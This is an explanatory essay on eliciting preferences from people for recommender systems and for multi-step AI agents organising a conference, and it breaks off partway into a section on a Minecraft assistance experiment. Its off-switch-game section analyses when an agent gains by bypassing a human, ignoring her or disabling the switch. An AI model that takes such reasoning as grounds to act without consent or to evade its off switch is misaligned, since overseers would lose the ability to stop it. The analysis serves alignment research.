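# Dialogue over preferences with AI agents that act over many steps

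## Preference dialogue when the system only recommends

Preference elicitation means finding out what a person wants by asking questions, showing options or observing choices. Market researchers use interviews and questionnaires. Recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or hotels, rely mostly on clicks and ratings. Elicitation becomes a preference dialogue when the person and the system can ask, propose, object and revise until they agree on what the system should do.

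Much of the research on dialogue over preferences concerns systems that only recommend. Language models now also work as agents, which are AI systems that take actions through tools, many of them without a human decision in between. An agent that books rooms, pays deposits and sends letters can act on a wrong guess about someone's wishes many times before anyone checks. The recommending case still comes first here because it is simpler and most of the vocabulary in the later models comes from it.

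A preference is a ranking of options. If a person prefers option x to option z, we write x ≻ z. A utility function u assigns each option a number so that u(x) > u(z) exactly when x ≻ z. Under uncertainty, the size of the gaps between these numbers also matters, because the system has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large one. The system does not know u, so it holds a belief b(θ), which gives a probability for each possible account θ of what the person wants. Elicitation is anything that changes this belief. The system asks a question q, gets an answer y, and updates b(θ) to b(θ | q, y). Advice is a proposed option x̂ that takes effect only if the person adopts it. If she refuses, she keeps x₀, the option she already had.

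### The one-step loop

Suppose a system suggests conference venues to a woman one at a time. She wants either low cost or quiet but has not said which, so the system starts with a probability of 0.5 on each. At each turn, it asks a question or proposes a venue, she answers the question or accepts, refuses or corrects the proposal, and the system updates its probabilities. It should stop when the improvement another answer would make to its best suggestion, called the value of information, is too small to justify bothering her.

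The revision follows Bayes' rule:

b(θ | q, y) = P(y | θ, q) · b(θ) / Σ P(y | θ′, q) · b(θ′)

The system multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by how likely her answer would be if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the results so they add up to one. Suppose it proposes a cheap hotel beside a motorway, and she refuses. Someone who wants a low price would refuse that hotel perhaps one time in five, for some unrelated reason, while someone who wants quiet would refuse it nine times in ten.

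| What she wants | Belief before | Chance of a refusal | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Quiet | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.82 |

The system next proposes an expensive country house. If a quiet-seeker accepts it with probability 0.8 and a bargain-hunter with probability 0.1, her acceptance raises the belief in "quiet" to 0.97. A correction can raise the belief as far in one exchange. If she had answered the first proposal with "too noisy", which a quiet-seeker would say with probability 0.6 and a bargain-hunter with probability 0.02, the belief would have gone straight from 0.50 to 0.97.

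All of this depends on the numbers in the third column, which are assumptions about how people answer. They should never be zero. If the system had assumed that a bargain-hunter always takes the cheap hotel, one refusal would have permanently ruled out "low cost".

The same loop works when the two sides exchange arguments instead of venues. In *Approximating Human Models During Argumentation-based Dialogues* (2024), an agent keeps a probability distribution over possible models of the human and revises it after every argument from either side. When the argument is its own, the agent factors in the human's trust in it as a probability, so an argument the human only half trusts counts for less than one the human fully accepts.

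### Letting a language model ask the questions

Real wishes can rarely be reduced to a list of two. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2025) have a language model question the person in free text, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). The model reads the conversation so far and writes the next question. Afterwards, a model reads the whole transcript and predicts how the person would judge cases that never came up. The method uses the transcript instead of an explicit probability distribution over wishes.

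Formally they want to minimise, on average over users,

α · C + β · A

where C is the cost of the dialogue to the person (the words she has to type, for instance) and A is the distance between the model's judgments and hers. The weights α and β say how much each matters. GATE does not optimise this sum. It simply prompts the model to ask the most informative question it can, and the experiments hold the cost at five minutes per person and compare accuracy.

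Li and colleagues chose three domains in which no single correct answer exists for a model to have learned in advance:

- online articles, where the model had to predict which of 16 pieces a participant would want to read;
- the ethics of stealing a loaf of bread, with 28 scenarios to judge;
- the format of email addresses, with 54 strings that the participant either did or did not consider well formed.

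The researchers registered the experiments and analyses in advance and recruited 388 people, 19 to 31 for each combination of domain and method. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 both asked the questions and made the predictions. It questioned people in one of three ways: by inventing examples for them to label, by asking yes-or-no questions, or by asking open-ended questions. For comparison, other participants spent up to five minutes describing their preferences in writing. In the article domain, two further groups labelled real news items, which the system picked at random for one group and picked to cover a wide range of topics for the other.

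The score was the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual answer. A model that put 0.8 on "yes" scored 0.8 if the person said yes and 0.2 if they said no. Li and colleagues tracked the improvement in this score minute by minute and took the area under the curve, which rewards methods that learn quickly.

In all three domains, all three styles of question beat having no information about the person, although for email addresses the improvement was statistically significant only for the invented examples. Open-ended questions beat every other method for articles and email addresses, and matched written descriptions for the stolen bread. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that GATE beat written descriptions in 6 of 10 settings on the absolute score and in 7 of 10 on the area under the curve. Participants also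 found answering questions no more tiring than writing a description, and often less so.

These results are real but modest, and much of the advantage is speed. When Li and colleagues compared only the final scores after five minutes, GATE generally stayed ahead, but often not significantly, because its scores rose early and then levelled off. In the email domain, the groups that answered GATE's questions had only about 20 people each, and the written descriptions were so poor that the model did slightly worse with them than with no information about people's preferences. One participant wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk and then accepted one that ended in .edu. The study also used a model that has long been surpassed, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to hold for current systems.

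The finding that will probably hold up best is that people leave things out when they describe their preferences, and notice only when they see concrete cases. People who wrote descriptions of their taste in articles rated their own coverage at 5.3 out of 7 before they saw the test cases and 3.9 afterwards. In the stolen-bread task, the rating fell from 5.4 to 4.8. This is a reason to show people options early, even when they are sure they have explained themselves.

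When the team tried Mixtral, an open model, as the questioner, it tended to keep asking about the first interest a participant named. One man who mentioned post-apocalyptic fiction got more than ten questions about it. He asked to talk about running instead, and the next question was about running as preparation for emergencies.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the questioning had changed what people wanted. For each test case, they compared the share of "yes" answers among people the model had questioned with the share among people who had only written a description, and found no shift. Comparing groups would miss individual changes that cancelled out, and the conversations lasted five minutes and were about low-stakes matters.

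### Asking instead of inferring from behaviour

In GATE, the dialogue comes before the work, while an older line of research places it during the work. *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2022) is about support agents, programs that remind people to exercise or help them eat better. It proposes that whenever the support no longer fits, the program and the user should discuss it until it does. In the paper's example, a man called John gives the program his ideal exercise schedule and later tires of it, but the program keeps sending reminders from the old plan. In the dialogue, the program asks whether he has lost his motivation, and he answers that he only wants more variety and would like to swim.

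The alternative they had in mind was inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infers what a person values from what the person does. Chen and colleagues gave several reasons for asking directly:

- Behaviour shows what people do now, while a support agent exists to help them do what they do not yet do.
- Goals and values are hard to recover from behavioural data, since people differ and often act against their own values.
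- Models built from such data are hard for the user to understand or correct.
- The techniques that tailor an app to its user can also steer the user towards whatever serves the app's owner.

The first reason seems to me the strongest, and it applies to almost any assistant. A program that only watched John skip the gym might well infer that he prefers to stay home. The last reason is weaker, because a conversation can steer people too, and Chen and colleagues claim only that dialogue may reduce the risk.

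Their evidence at that stage came from two online focus groups with 13 people in all, enough to find problems but too few to measure them. Participants kept asking why the program could not just learn from their behaviour. In response, Chen and colleagues conjecture that a user cannot have correct support, no tracking and no questions all at once, and that people will differ in which of the three they give up. Participants also disliked some of the program's questions. They described feeling judged, guilty or confused when it raised a lapse or asked what the lapse revealed about their values.

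Chen, van Riemsdijk and colleagues (2025) later measured this in *Why don't you do what you said you would?*, an experiment with 234 people. Each participant named a health goal and three situations in which they might fail to keep to it, and a chatbot then asked about one of the three. Some participants got a chain of "why" questions, some got open questions on set topics (company, circumstances and values), and some got multiple-choice questions on the same topics. The multiple-choice group rated the resulting account of their reasons as less complete than the group with open questions on set topics did. The "why" group rated the experience about 0.4 points lower on a seven-point scale than that same open-question group. Participants' existing proneness to shame predicted how much shame and guilt they felt, while the style of questioning did not emerge as a predictor of shame. Because every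 participant had a dialogue, the experiment cannot show whether the questions or the lapse itself made people feel guilty.

*Human-Agent Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, 2026), a doctoral thesis that collects this work, adds a reason that matters more once a system acts on its own. A program that has to explain its model of the user to that user needs a model she can read and therefore correct.

### Why this setting forgives mistakes

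Both lines of work report many wrong guesses but hardly any harm, largely because four features of the setting limit the consequences of errors.

1. **The person judges one item at a time.** She has an article or a venue in front of her, and she can usually tell whether she likes it.
2. **She sees the item before it takes effect.** A recommended hotel is only a line on a screen until she books it.
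3. **Refusal costs little.** She loses a few seconds and keeps what she had, which is also where the safety of advice comes from.
4. **Little happens between exchanges.** The system proposes and waits, so a wrong belief produces one bad suggestion before her reply corrects it.

A system that only recommends can still lose users by ignoring what they ask for. One focus-group participant said he would uninstall an app that kept pestering him after a clear request to stop, which would end the dialogue. But a user who leaves a recommender has nothing to undo, because the system has not acted for them.

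The features also make preferences easier to learn. In the worked example, the refusal was informative because it concerned one hotel with one obvious fault. If she had refused a package of venue, menu and travel plan, the system would have had to guess which part she minded.

### An agent with ten steps to take

Now let the same woman hand over the whole job. She asks an agent to organise the conference, and she still wants either low cost or a quiet venue and still has not said which. The agent has about ten steps ahead of it:

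1. compare venues
2. choose one
3. pay the deposit
4. send the invitations
5. collect the replies
6. book the speakers' travel
7. reserve hotel rooms
8. order the catering
9. publish the programme
10. pay the balance

The standard model for this kind of problem is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a), a numerical proxy for what the person wants. Here a state is what the agent has booked, paid and announced so far, and paying the deposit is an action. An agent acts by a policy π, a rule that assigns an action a = π(s) to each state. Following the policy produces a course of action, or trajectory, τ = (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_T). A single recommendation is the special case with one action.

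The agent doesn't know the reward function, R. The motorway hotel scores well under one version of R, and the country house scores well under the other. The uncertainty is the same as when the system only suggested venues, and one short question would still settle it, but a wrong guess would now do far more harm.

The conference removes all four of the features that made recommendation forgiving, though not all at once. While the agent is still comparing venues, nothing is at stake. Once it has chosen one, the organiser can no longer judge each item separately, because the venue determines the price of the hotel rooms and the length of everybody's journey. Unless the agent stops to show her, it pays the deposit from her account before she has seen what the money is for. If she refuses after that, she loses at least the deposit, and once the invitations have gone out she also has to write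 an awkward letter to every guest. The agent can also go from the third step to the eighth between two of her messages, basing each booking on the same unchecked guess. If it showed her every step in advance, it would interrupt her ten times, and at the second interruption she would still be approving a venue without knowing what the travel will cost.

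## What preferences are about when the system carries out a whole task

The organiser will have to live with everything the agent does, from the first search to the final payment, so they should judge the whole course of action τ.

Suppose the agent could organise the conference in two ways that end with the same hall, date, speakers and price. In one run it checks with her before it pays the deposit, reserves rooms at one hotel and lets the speakers reply when they can. In the other it pays without asking, holds rooms at three hotels until the last free day for cancelling, and hurries the speakers along by telling each of them that only one slot is left. Most organisers would rank the first run higher, although the two conferences are identical. At least four kinds of preference can enter such a ranking:

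- about the result, which is the same in both runs;
- about the way the agent reaches it, since the second run involves lying to the speakers;
- about side effects, here the two hotels left with empty rooms;
- about being consulted, because she might have approved the deposit gladly and still mind that the agent didn't ask.

The usual formal model handles preferences about the result of a task more easily than other preferences about the task. It scores the state and action at each step and adds up the scores, U(τ) = Σ R(s_t, a_t). Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that such a sum has trouble with preferences that extend over time, such as wanting a promise to be kept. If the agent promises the catering to a local firm in step two and orders from someone else in step eight, the order is wrong only because of the promise. Unless the description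 of the state in step eight still records the promise, the reward function gives the order the same score whether or not the agent made the promise. A designer can add this record, but must first realize that promises matter to the task.

### Nearly ten million courses of action

If an agent has 5 possible actions at each of 10 steps, there are 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 courses of action. Twenty-three yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2²³ = 8,388,608 of them, so it takes at least 24 to guarantee finding the one the user likes best.

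No real conversation would get close to that minimum, because it would require questions like "is your favourite among these 4.9 million?", which nobody can answer. If the agent can only show her two complete courses and ask which is better, and knows nothing about how her preferences are related, it needs 9,765,624 comparisons to find the best one, because every other course must lose at least one comparison.

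The way out is to assume that she cares about a few features. Say the agent describes each course by its cost, noise and delay, and scores it as

U(τ) = −(cost + w₁ · noise + w₂ · delay)

Now it has to learn only two exchange rates: how much money she would give up for a quieter hall, and how much for one day less of waiting. If each answer halves the possible range of a rate, seven answers narrow it to less than 1% of the original range. Fourteen answers, seven for each rate, are then enough to rank all the courses, apart from near-ties.

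With this shortcut, the agent cannot learn about anything missing from the list. Two courses with equal cost, noise and delay get equal scores even if one of them breaks the promise to the caterer, and asking more questions about cost, noise and delay will never help the agent tell them apart. If she turns down the course with the broken promise and it happens to be slightly noisier, the agent will also wrongly conclude that she is very sensitive to noise.

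A person can also narrow the possibilities by stating rules about parts of the task. Das, Doppa and colleagues (2018), in *Preference-Guided Planning*, built a planner that breaks a task into sub-tasks and asks an expert for advice when it scores several ways of doing so about equally. The expert answers with a rule that states which methods to prefer and which to avoid for a given sub-task under given conditions. The rule can be as general as the expert likes. Someone planning a house might require that the base be deeper than ten feet, or that the foundation be a third of the building's height. In the conference example, a rule against one of the five actions at one step removes 1,953,125 courses of action.

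### What a comparison of two partial runs reveals

Complete runs are long, so researchers who train systems on human comparisons often ask people which of two short segments of behaviour is better. The answer is useful only if the system has correct information about what the person was judging, which may be what each segment had achieved so far or how good the decisions in it were.

The common assumption is that she judges the reward collected within the segment, called the partial return. Writing G(σ) for the sum of rewards in segment σ,

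P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = f(G(σ₁) − G(σ₂)), with f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

so equal sums give a probability of one half, and a larger gap makes the answer more predictable. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people respond to regret instead, meaning how far a segment departs from the best possible decisions:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = f(regret(σ₂) − regret(σ₁))

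regret(σ) = V*(s_start) − [G(σ) + V*(s_end)]

Here V*(s) is the largest total reward still obtainable from state s. This version of regret applies when every action has a certain outcome.

The two models can give opposite answers. Suppose the best hall is on hold until Friday, and the agent can either pay the deposit or let the hold lapse. Paying reduces the reward by 2. Later rewards total 10 if the agent has secured the hall and 3 if it hasn't, so the best total at the start is 10 − 2 = 8.

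| Segment | Reward so far | Best still obtainable | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays the deposit | −2 | 10 | 8 − (−2 + 10) = 0 |
| Lets the hold lapse | 0 | 3 | 8 − (0 + 3) = 5 |

Under partial return, the probability that the organiser prefers the segment with the payment is only 0.12, because that segment has cost money and earned nothing yet. Under regret, the probability is 0.99. Knox and colleagues illustrate the same reversal with two cars, one that scrapes a wall while escaping a crash and one that speeds towards the wall but has not hit it yet.

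Knox and colleagues collected real human comparisons in a simulated grid world. The regret model predicted these comparisons better than the partial return model did, and the reward functions learned with it led to behaviour that fitted human preferences better. Knox and colleagues also proved that unlimited comparisons made according to regret identify a reward function with the same best policies as the true one, whereas comparisons made according to partial return are not guaranteed to do so.

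*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when a system assumes the wrong preference model. An action's advantage is its regret with the sign reversed, and it measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. The regret formula is the partial-return formula with advantages in place of rewards. If a system assumes people are judging reward when they are judging decisions, it will therefore learn advantages and treat them as rewards. For example, it might learn a penalty of 5 for letting a hold lapse when the hall is the only good one, then wrongly apply the same penalty when three equally good halls are free.

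A poor decision can turn out well by chance, as when the agent books an open-air dinner in April without a tent and the sun shines. When outcomes are uncertain, the regret model compares each action's expected result with the best expected result, so it still counts the booking as a mistake. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, also consider a model based on the change in expected return, under which the good weather counts in the agent's favor.

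They then tested whether an interface could lead people to answer according to a chosen model. Showing participants the calculated regret or partial return brought their answers close to the corresponding model, and so did training them. Changing only the question's wording also helped, though the effect was significant only for some models in some settings. When participants had to apply their training in a new domain, they followed no single model, perhaps because they were tired. It is therefore better to ask the organiser either which run had the better outcome or which had the better decisions, because "which do you prefer?" leaves her to choose the standard.

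Asking about decisions also has a drawback. The regret model assumes that people can recognise a good decision, and an organiser who has never hired a caterer may not be able to. Partial return and regret predict the same answers when two runs begin in the same state, continue until the task is finished and involve no chance. Showing the organiser complete runs therefore removes much of the ambiguity, although it gives her more to take in.

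### Goals stated for an imagined agent

The organiser usually gives an instruction before she sees what the agent did or might do, and she words it for the behaviour she expects. If she asks for "a hall for eighty in May", she may expect the agent to phone a venue and hold a date without charge, because her last assistant worked that way. An agent that can only use a booking site may buy a non-refundable reservation. It would have followed her instruction, and she had no reason to mention refunds when she gave it.

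Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Goal Alignment*, formalise this gap between expectation and behaviour in a deliberately simple setting, where a state is a set of facts and every action has a certain effect. Let T(π, I, D) be the state that plan π reaches from starting state I under a model D of what the agent can do. The agent's own model is D^R and its starting state I^R. The person attributes to it a possibly different model D^H and starting state I^H. She states a goal G^H, which is only part of her true goal G*. The stated goal is misaligned if there is some plan π for which

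T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊇ G^H but T(π, I^R, D^R) ⊉ G*

An agent can do everything a user asked for and still miss something the user wanted. In one example, a man asks a household robot for tea and tells it to fetch the ladder, climb up, and take the good leaves from the top of the cupboard. The robot can't climb ladders. Left to itself, it would use the poor leaves at the bottom, which satisfies the request for tea.

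The man's plan is useful even though the robot cannot carry it out. The robot can simulate the plan in the model he has in mind to find the state he expects, which must contain his true goal. If the robot can bring about that whole state by other means, it doesn't need to ask him anything. Otherwise it has to find out which of the expected facts matter. Fetching a ladder would be pointless if any tea would do, so that step suggests he wants the good leaves. The step fits equally well with the unlikely possibility that he wants the robot to use a ladder, so the robot should ask about that.

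Mechergui and Sreedharan argue that asking "is that all you need?" is bound to fail, since people leave out whatever they can't imagine going differently. Their algorithm asks about one fact at a time, such as whether the user would mind if the tea were not made with water. It stops when the robot has a plan that meets every wish the user might still have, or when it is clear that no such plan exists. The method can also represent side effects, by adding the absence of an unwanted fact to the goal, and requirements on how the result is reached, by turning them into facts about the final state.

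They tested it on 25 standard planning problems. In 13 of them, the algorithm found a suitable plan without asking any questions, where asking about every candidate fact would have taken 13 to 69. It saved few questions in the small block-stacking problems, and in one of them it asked an average of 6.4 out of a possible 7. No people took part. The researchers made the "human" model by deleting random parts of the true one, and they gave the algorithm full access to the "human" model. A real agent would have to work out what the organiser believes about it, which may be as hard as working out what she wants. The formal result still shows that an agent can misread a sincere instruction if it ignores what she expected it to do.

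### Turning a conversation into a judge of behaviour

In *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2025) try to learn judgments about whole runs by talking about examples. Their system, Interactive-Reflective Dialogue Alignment, produces a reward model, a program that scores an agent's behaviour on the person's behalf. It works as follows:

1. The person names a value, such as respect. The system sorts recorded runs into clusters and shows her the most typical run from each, so that she sees varied behaviour.
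2. She explains in a few words whether each run is respectful.
3. A language model guesses which features she is going by and suggests others. She responds, and can go back and revise her explanations.
4. The language model gives each new run a probability p₁ of being respectful and p₀ of being disrespectful. The system asks her about the run with the highest uncertainty, 1 − |p₁ − p₀|.
5. From then on, the language model uses the conversation to label any further run as respectful or not.

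In the first study, 21 people judged an agent that picked apples and collected rubbish in a grid of four orchards, each with a different owner. In the second, nine people decided whether a self-driving car should swerve in dilemmas where someone would be harmed either way. After the conversation, each participant labelled 50 cases, and the researchers tested the reward models on 20 of them. The first results column shows balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on respectful and disrespectful runs, so guessing scores 50%.

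| Method | Examples per person (study 1 / study 2) | Respect in the orchards | Car dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue with reflection | 4 / 6 | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without the reflective dialogue | 4 / 6 | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network for each person | 30 / 30 | 59% | 79% |
| One small network for everyone | 30 / 30 | 48% | 77% |

Reflection improved the language model's predictions in both studies, by 9 points (95% confidence interval 5 to 13) and 12 points (4 to 27). With reflection, the language model beat the neural networks only on respect, where participants disagreed more with one another. On the car dilemmas, a simple network trained on a person's own labels did much better than the language model.

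The dialogue needed few examples but took longer than labelling. In the first study it took 16 minutes on average, while labelling all 50 runs took under 14. In the second it took over 18 minutes and labelling took 12, and labelling also gave the more accurate model. Participants did the labelling last, when they already knew the task, which may have made it faster.

For an agent with a long task, what people said about respect matters more than the accuracy figures. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024), a longer account of the same studies, lists 12 features that participants used. One person cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, three people used seven features each, and only one pair of participants used the same set. Several features depended on the order of events. Some participants wanted the agent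 to pick up rubbish before it took an apple, and some accepted trespassing if the other agent had trespassed first. A fixed list of features such as cost, noise and delay would have missed most of this.

These results call for caution because all the participants came from one university, and only the orchard study tested judgments of behaviour over time. The car dilemmas each involve a single choice. Nobody trained an agent with the resulting reward models, and an agent trained with one that is wrong about a third of the time could learn bad habits. The two accounts also name different language models, GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 and GPT-3.5 in 2025, and both are now old.

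### Rules that carry over to new tasks

The reward model in those studies depends on a long transcript that the person is unlikely to reread. *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making* (Hyk and Saisubramanian, 2026) has the language model condense the conversation into a short list of rules. The system, CLIPR, starts with sample requests and possible responses, and asks the user about differences between the responses that the conversation has not yet settled. Later it monitors how often its choices match the user's. If accuracy drops unusually far, it can ask again and revise the rules, but it keeps the revision only if the new rules do at least as well as the old ones on the decisions the user has judged since the last update.

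In a study with 30 people, CLIPR asked up to five questions about kitchen preferences and then made choices in 55 scenarios. Fourteen resembled the examples it had started from, and the other 41 introduced new objects or social situations or took place outside the kitchen. In the familiar scenarios, CLIPR chose correctly 84.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for GATE, the questioning method from the previous section, which works from the raw transcript. In the new ones, CLIPR scored 87.3% and GATE 85.3%, and CLIPR's only statistically significant lead was over CIPHER, a method that learns from users' corrections (80.5%). The rules carry over to new tasks, but in this study using the raw transcript worked about as well there.

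The stronger argument for rules is that people can read them. In one published excerpt, a participant asked the system to avoid caffeine after 2 pm, but the resulting rule was to avoid caffeinated drinks after lunch. A user can spot that error far more easily in a list of four rules than inside a model. Rules that one language model wrote also often worked when another model applied them, so a person who changes systems may be able to keep her preferences.

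CLIPR has so far handled only single decisions with a fixed set of options, and it assumes that preferences stay the same. It also relies on the user to say after each decision whether that decision was right. The conference organiser may not find out until May that the caterer was a bad choice, and her complaint won't show which rule caused the mistake. But CLIPR's rule format would suit longer tasks, because a rule can cover how the agent works as easily as the result, for example "never invent a deadline" or "ask me before paying for anything non-refundable".

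### When there is no preference to find

All of these methods assume that the person has a ranking for the system to discover. Tan and colleagues object that people often have none. Someone choosing between a democratic country where she risks severe poverty and a secure one without political freedom may prefer neither, but also not consider them equally good. Tan and colleagues call this a preferential gap.

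A small change to one option can test whether a person has a gap in her preferences or is indifferent. Suppose the organiser can't choose between a course of action that honours the promise to the local caterer and one that lets students attend free of charge. If she were indifferent, saving 10 euros on either would make her prefer it. If she still can't choose, no utility function can represent her preferences, because a function that gave both options equal utility would have to rank one higher once it became less expensive. Tan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences. Courses of action probably make gaps more common, since they combine money, honesty, other people's interests and the person's own wish for control, and few people have had to weigh these against each other.

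This is a serious problem for the belief updating described in the previous section. If the system requires an answer, the organiser will pick something, and the system will treat a near-random reply as evidence about a ranking that doesn't exist. Tan and colleagues suggest representations that allow gaps, such as a range of values for each option or separate scores for separate values.

One reply is that a conversation can help people form the preferences they lack. Tan and colleagues hold that people construct preferences from reasons and values, and the orchard study offers some support. Seven of the 21 participants revised their explanations, and several said in interviews that the examples or the system's suggestions had changed their idea of respect. But this finding also weakens the accuracy figures. Participants labelled the test cases after the conversation, so the system was partly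 predicting opinions it had helped to shape, while the comparison method had to predict them without access to the conversation in which some of them formed. It is unknown whether participants would still hold those opinions a week later.

The reply works best when the organiser hasn't thought about a trade-off. If she has thought about it and still can't rank the options, further questions will only produce arbitrary answers, so the agent should show her both options and let her decide. Much of what matters in a long task doesn't require such a ranking. Tan and colleagues argue that an AI assistant should follow the standards of a good assistant instead of only trying to satisfy preferences. By those standards, it shouldn't lie to the speakers, even if no one has asked the organiser about it.

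## Acting for someone whose goal is not fully known

In most of the methods so far, the agent first gets a reward function or a list of rules from a conversation or a set of comparisons, and then acts on it. But an agent organising a conference for someone keeps receiving evidence about what she wants while it works, because she answers some messages, deletes a draft or lets a booking stand. The assistance game is the main formal model of an agent that learns from such behaviour as it acts.

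### Two players and one reward

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard version. A person and an assistant act in the same world and share one reward function, R(s, a_H, a_A; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_A is the assistant's, and θ again stands for what the person wants. She knows θ, while the assistant has only a belief b(θ). In each round both see the state, both act, and both see what the other did. They try to maximise

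E[Σ γᵗ · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_A,t; θ)]

where γ is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. After each of her actions, the assistant revises its belief by Bayes' rule, just as the venue recommender did after each reply.

The person's answers, corrections and clicks on "stop" all count as actions here, and so does doing nothing. Suppose the agent puts the motorway hotel into a shared plan. An organiser who wants quiet would object seven times in ten, and one who wants low cost only one time in ten. An objection would raise the agent's belief that she wants quiet from 0.50 to 0.88, and silence would lower it to 0.25. But if there is an even chance that she never opened the plan, silence would lower it only to 0.41. An agent that takes hundreds of actions will often get no response, so it needs to know how much of its work she has looked at.

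An agent that learns a reward function first and optimises it afterwards expects to learn nothing more while it acts, so it can replace its uncertainty with an average. Suppose a motorway hotel is worth 10 to an organiser who wants low cost and 0 to one who wants quiet, a country house is worth the reverse, and a business hotel in town is worth 6 to either. If both preferences are equally likely, the business hotel has the highest average value, and the agent books it without asking. In an assistance game, the agent can ask the organiser which she prefers and then book a hotel worth 10 to her. Asking is worthwhile if the inconvenience to her is less than 4 on the same scale, so the designer doesn't need to add a separate rule for asking.

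The shared reward also gives the person a reason to teach. In an example from *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a woman makes two office items, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.52 and she maximizes the value of her own two items, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that started with no idea of θ will conclude that she prefers paperclips and make 90, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04, but the robot can infer that she values them about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50.

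The assistant therefore has to guess whether she is teaching or just working, and it can be wrong either way. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) proves that in any game with a shared reward, the pair does better when she teaches and the assistant takes her actions at face value than when she just works and the assistant assumes she is teaching, so an assistant that can't tell should take her actions at face value.

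The game also assumes that she knows θ from the start and that θ never changes. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops the first assumption. Its robot helps someone who chooses repeatedly between options while still learning which she likes, as an organiser might with her first few caterers. Methods that treat every choice as nearly optimal can fail with her, because she makes some choices just to try an option.

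### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small assistance game to analyse when an agent would let a person stop it. The agent is considering one action and has three options. It can bypass the person and act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the agent off.

Let the action be paying the deposit, and suppose it is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

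- Acting at once is worth 0.6 · 10 − 0.4 · 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a person who always judges rightly is worth 0.6 · 10 + 0.4 · 0 = 6.

Waiting is better by 4, the average loss she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with such a person the agent never does worse by waiting. It does strictly better whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is highly confident about which.

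Now let her err with probability e, so that she sometimes blocks a good payment and sometimes allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.6 · (1 − e) · 10 − 0.4 · e · 10 = 6 − 10e

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. More generally, if the agent thinks the action is good with probability p, and p is at least one half, waiting pays only while e < 1 − p. She has to be wrong less often than the agent would be if it went ahead without her. If she pressed the switch at random, e would be 0.5 and waiting would be worth 1, so the agent would do better to ignore her.

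Sometimes an agent should not let a person switch it off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. In their calculations, the person errs less often when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics.

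### Why her errors may grow over a long task

The game has a single step, and the person judges an action whose value is already settled. In a long task, she judges an intermediate step whose consequences are still to come. Whether the deposit was a good idea depends on travel and catering that haven't been arranged and replies that haven't arrived.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the organiser would misjudge the last step one time in ten, and each step still to come has a one-in-ten chance of making a right verdict wrong or a wrong one right. With n steps ahead, her probability of error is e = (1 − 0.8ⁿ⁺¹) / 2. The rates are invented, and the payoffs are the same as for the deposit above.

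| Step she is asked to approve | Steps still ahead | Her chance of error | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the balance | 0 | 0.10 | 5.00 |
| Order the catering | 2 | 0.24 | 3.56 |
| Send the invitations | 6 | 0.40 | 2.05 |
| Pay the deposit | 7 | 0.42 | 1.84 |

Acting at once is worth 2, so the agent would consult her about everything except the deposit, the early step that all the later ones depend on. It would skip consulting her there only because it thinks it can foresee the consequences better than she can. If it assumed that the future is as unclear to it as to her and set p to 0.5, it would wait for her as long as her choices were better than chance.

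Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that their game is limited because the person's decision is the only source of information about what she wants. An agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide for itself whether it should have stopped. A long task offers many such sources, including her old emails.

### A house in Minecraft

Planning in an assistance game is hard because the agent has to weigh both what each action would achieve and what the agent would learn from it. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two players interact repeatedly and the assistant sees only the person's actions. They measure success by assistance regret, the gap between the total reward earned and what the best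 joint policies would have earned in hindsight.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment. An assistant helps a person build a house in Minecraft without seeing the person's blueprint. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier studies. Each block that either player places or removes correctly earns one point, and each mistake loses one. The assistant can't ask questions, so it has to learn the goal from what the person builds and breaks.

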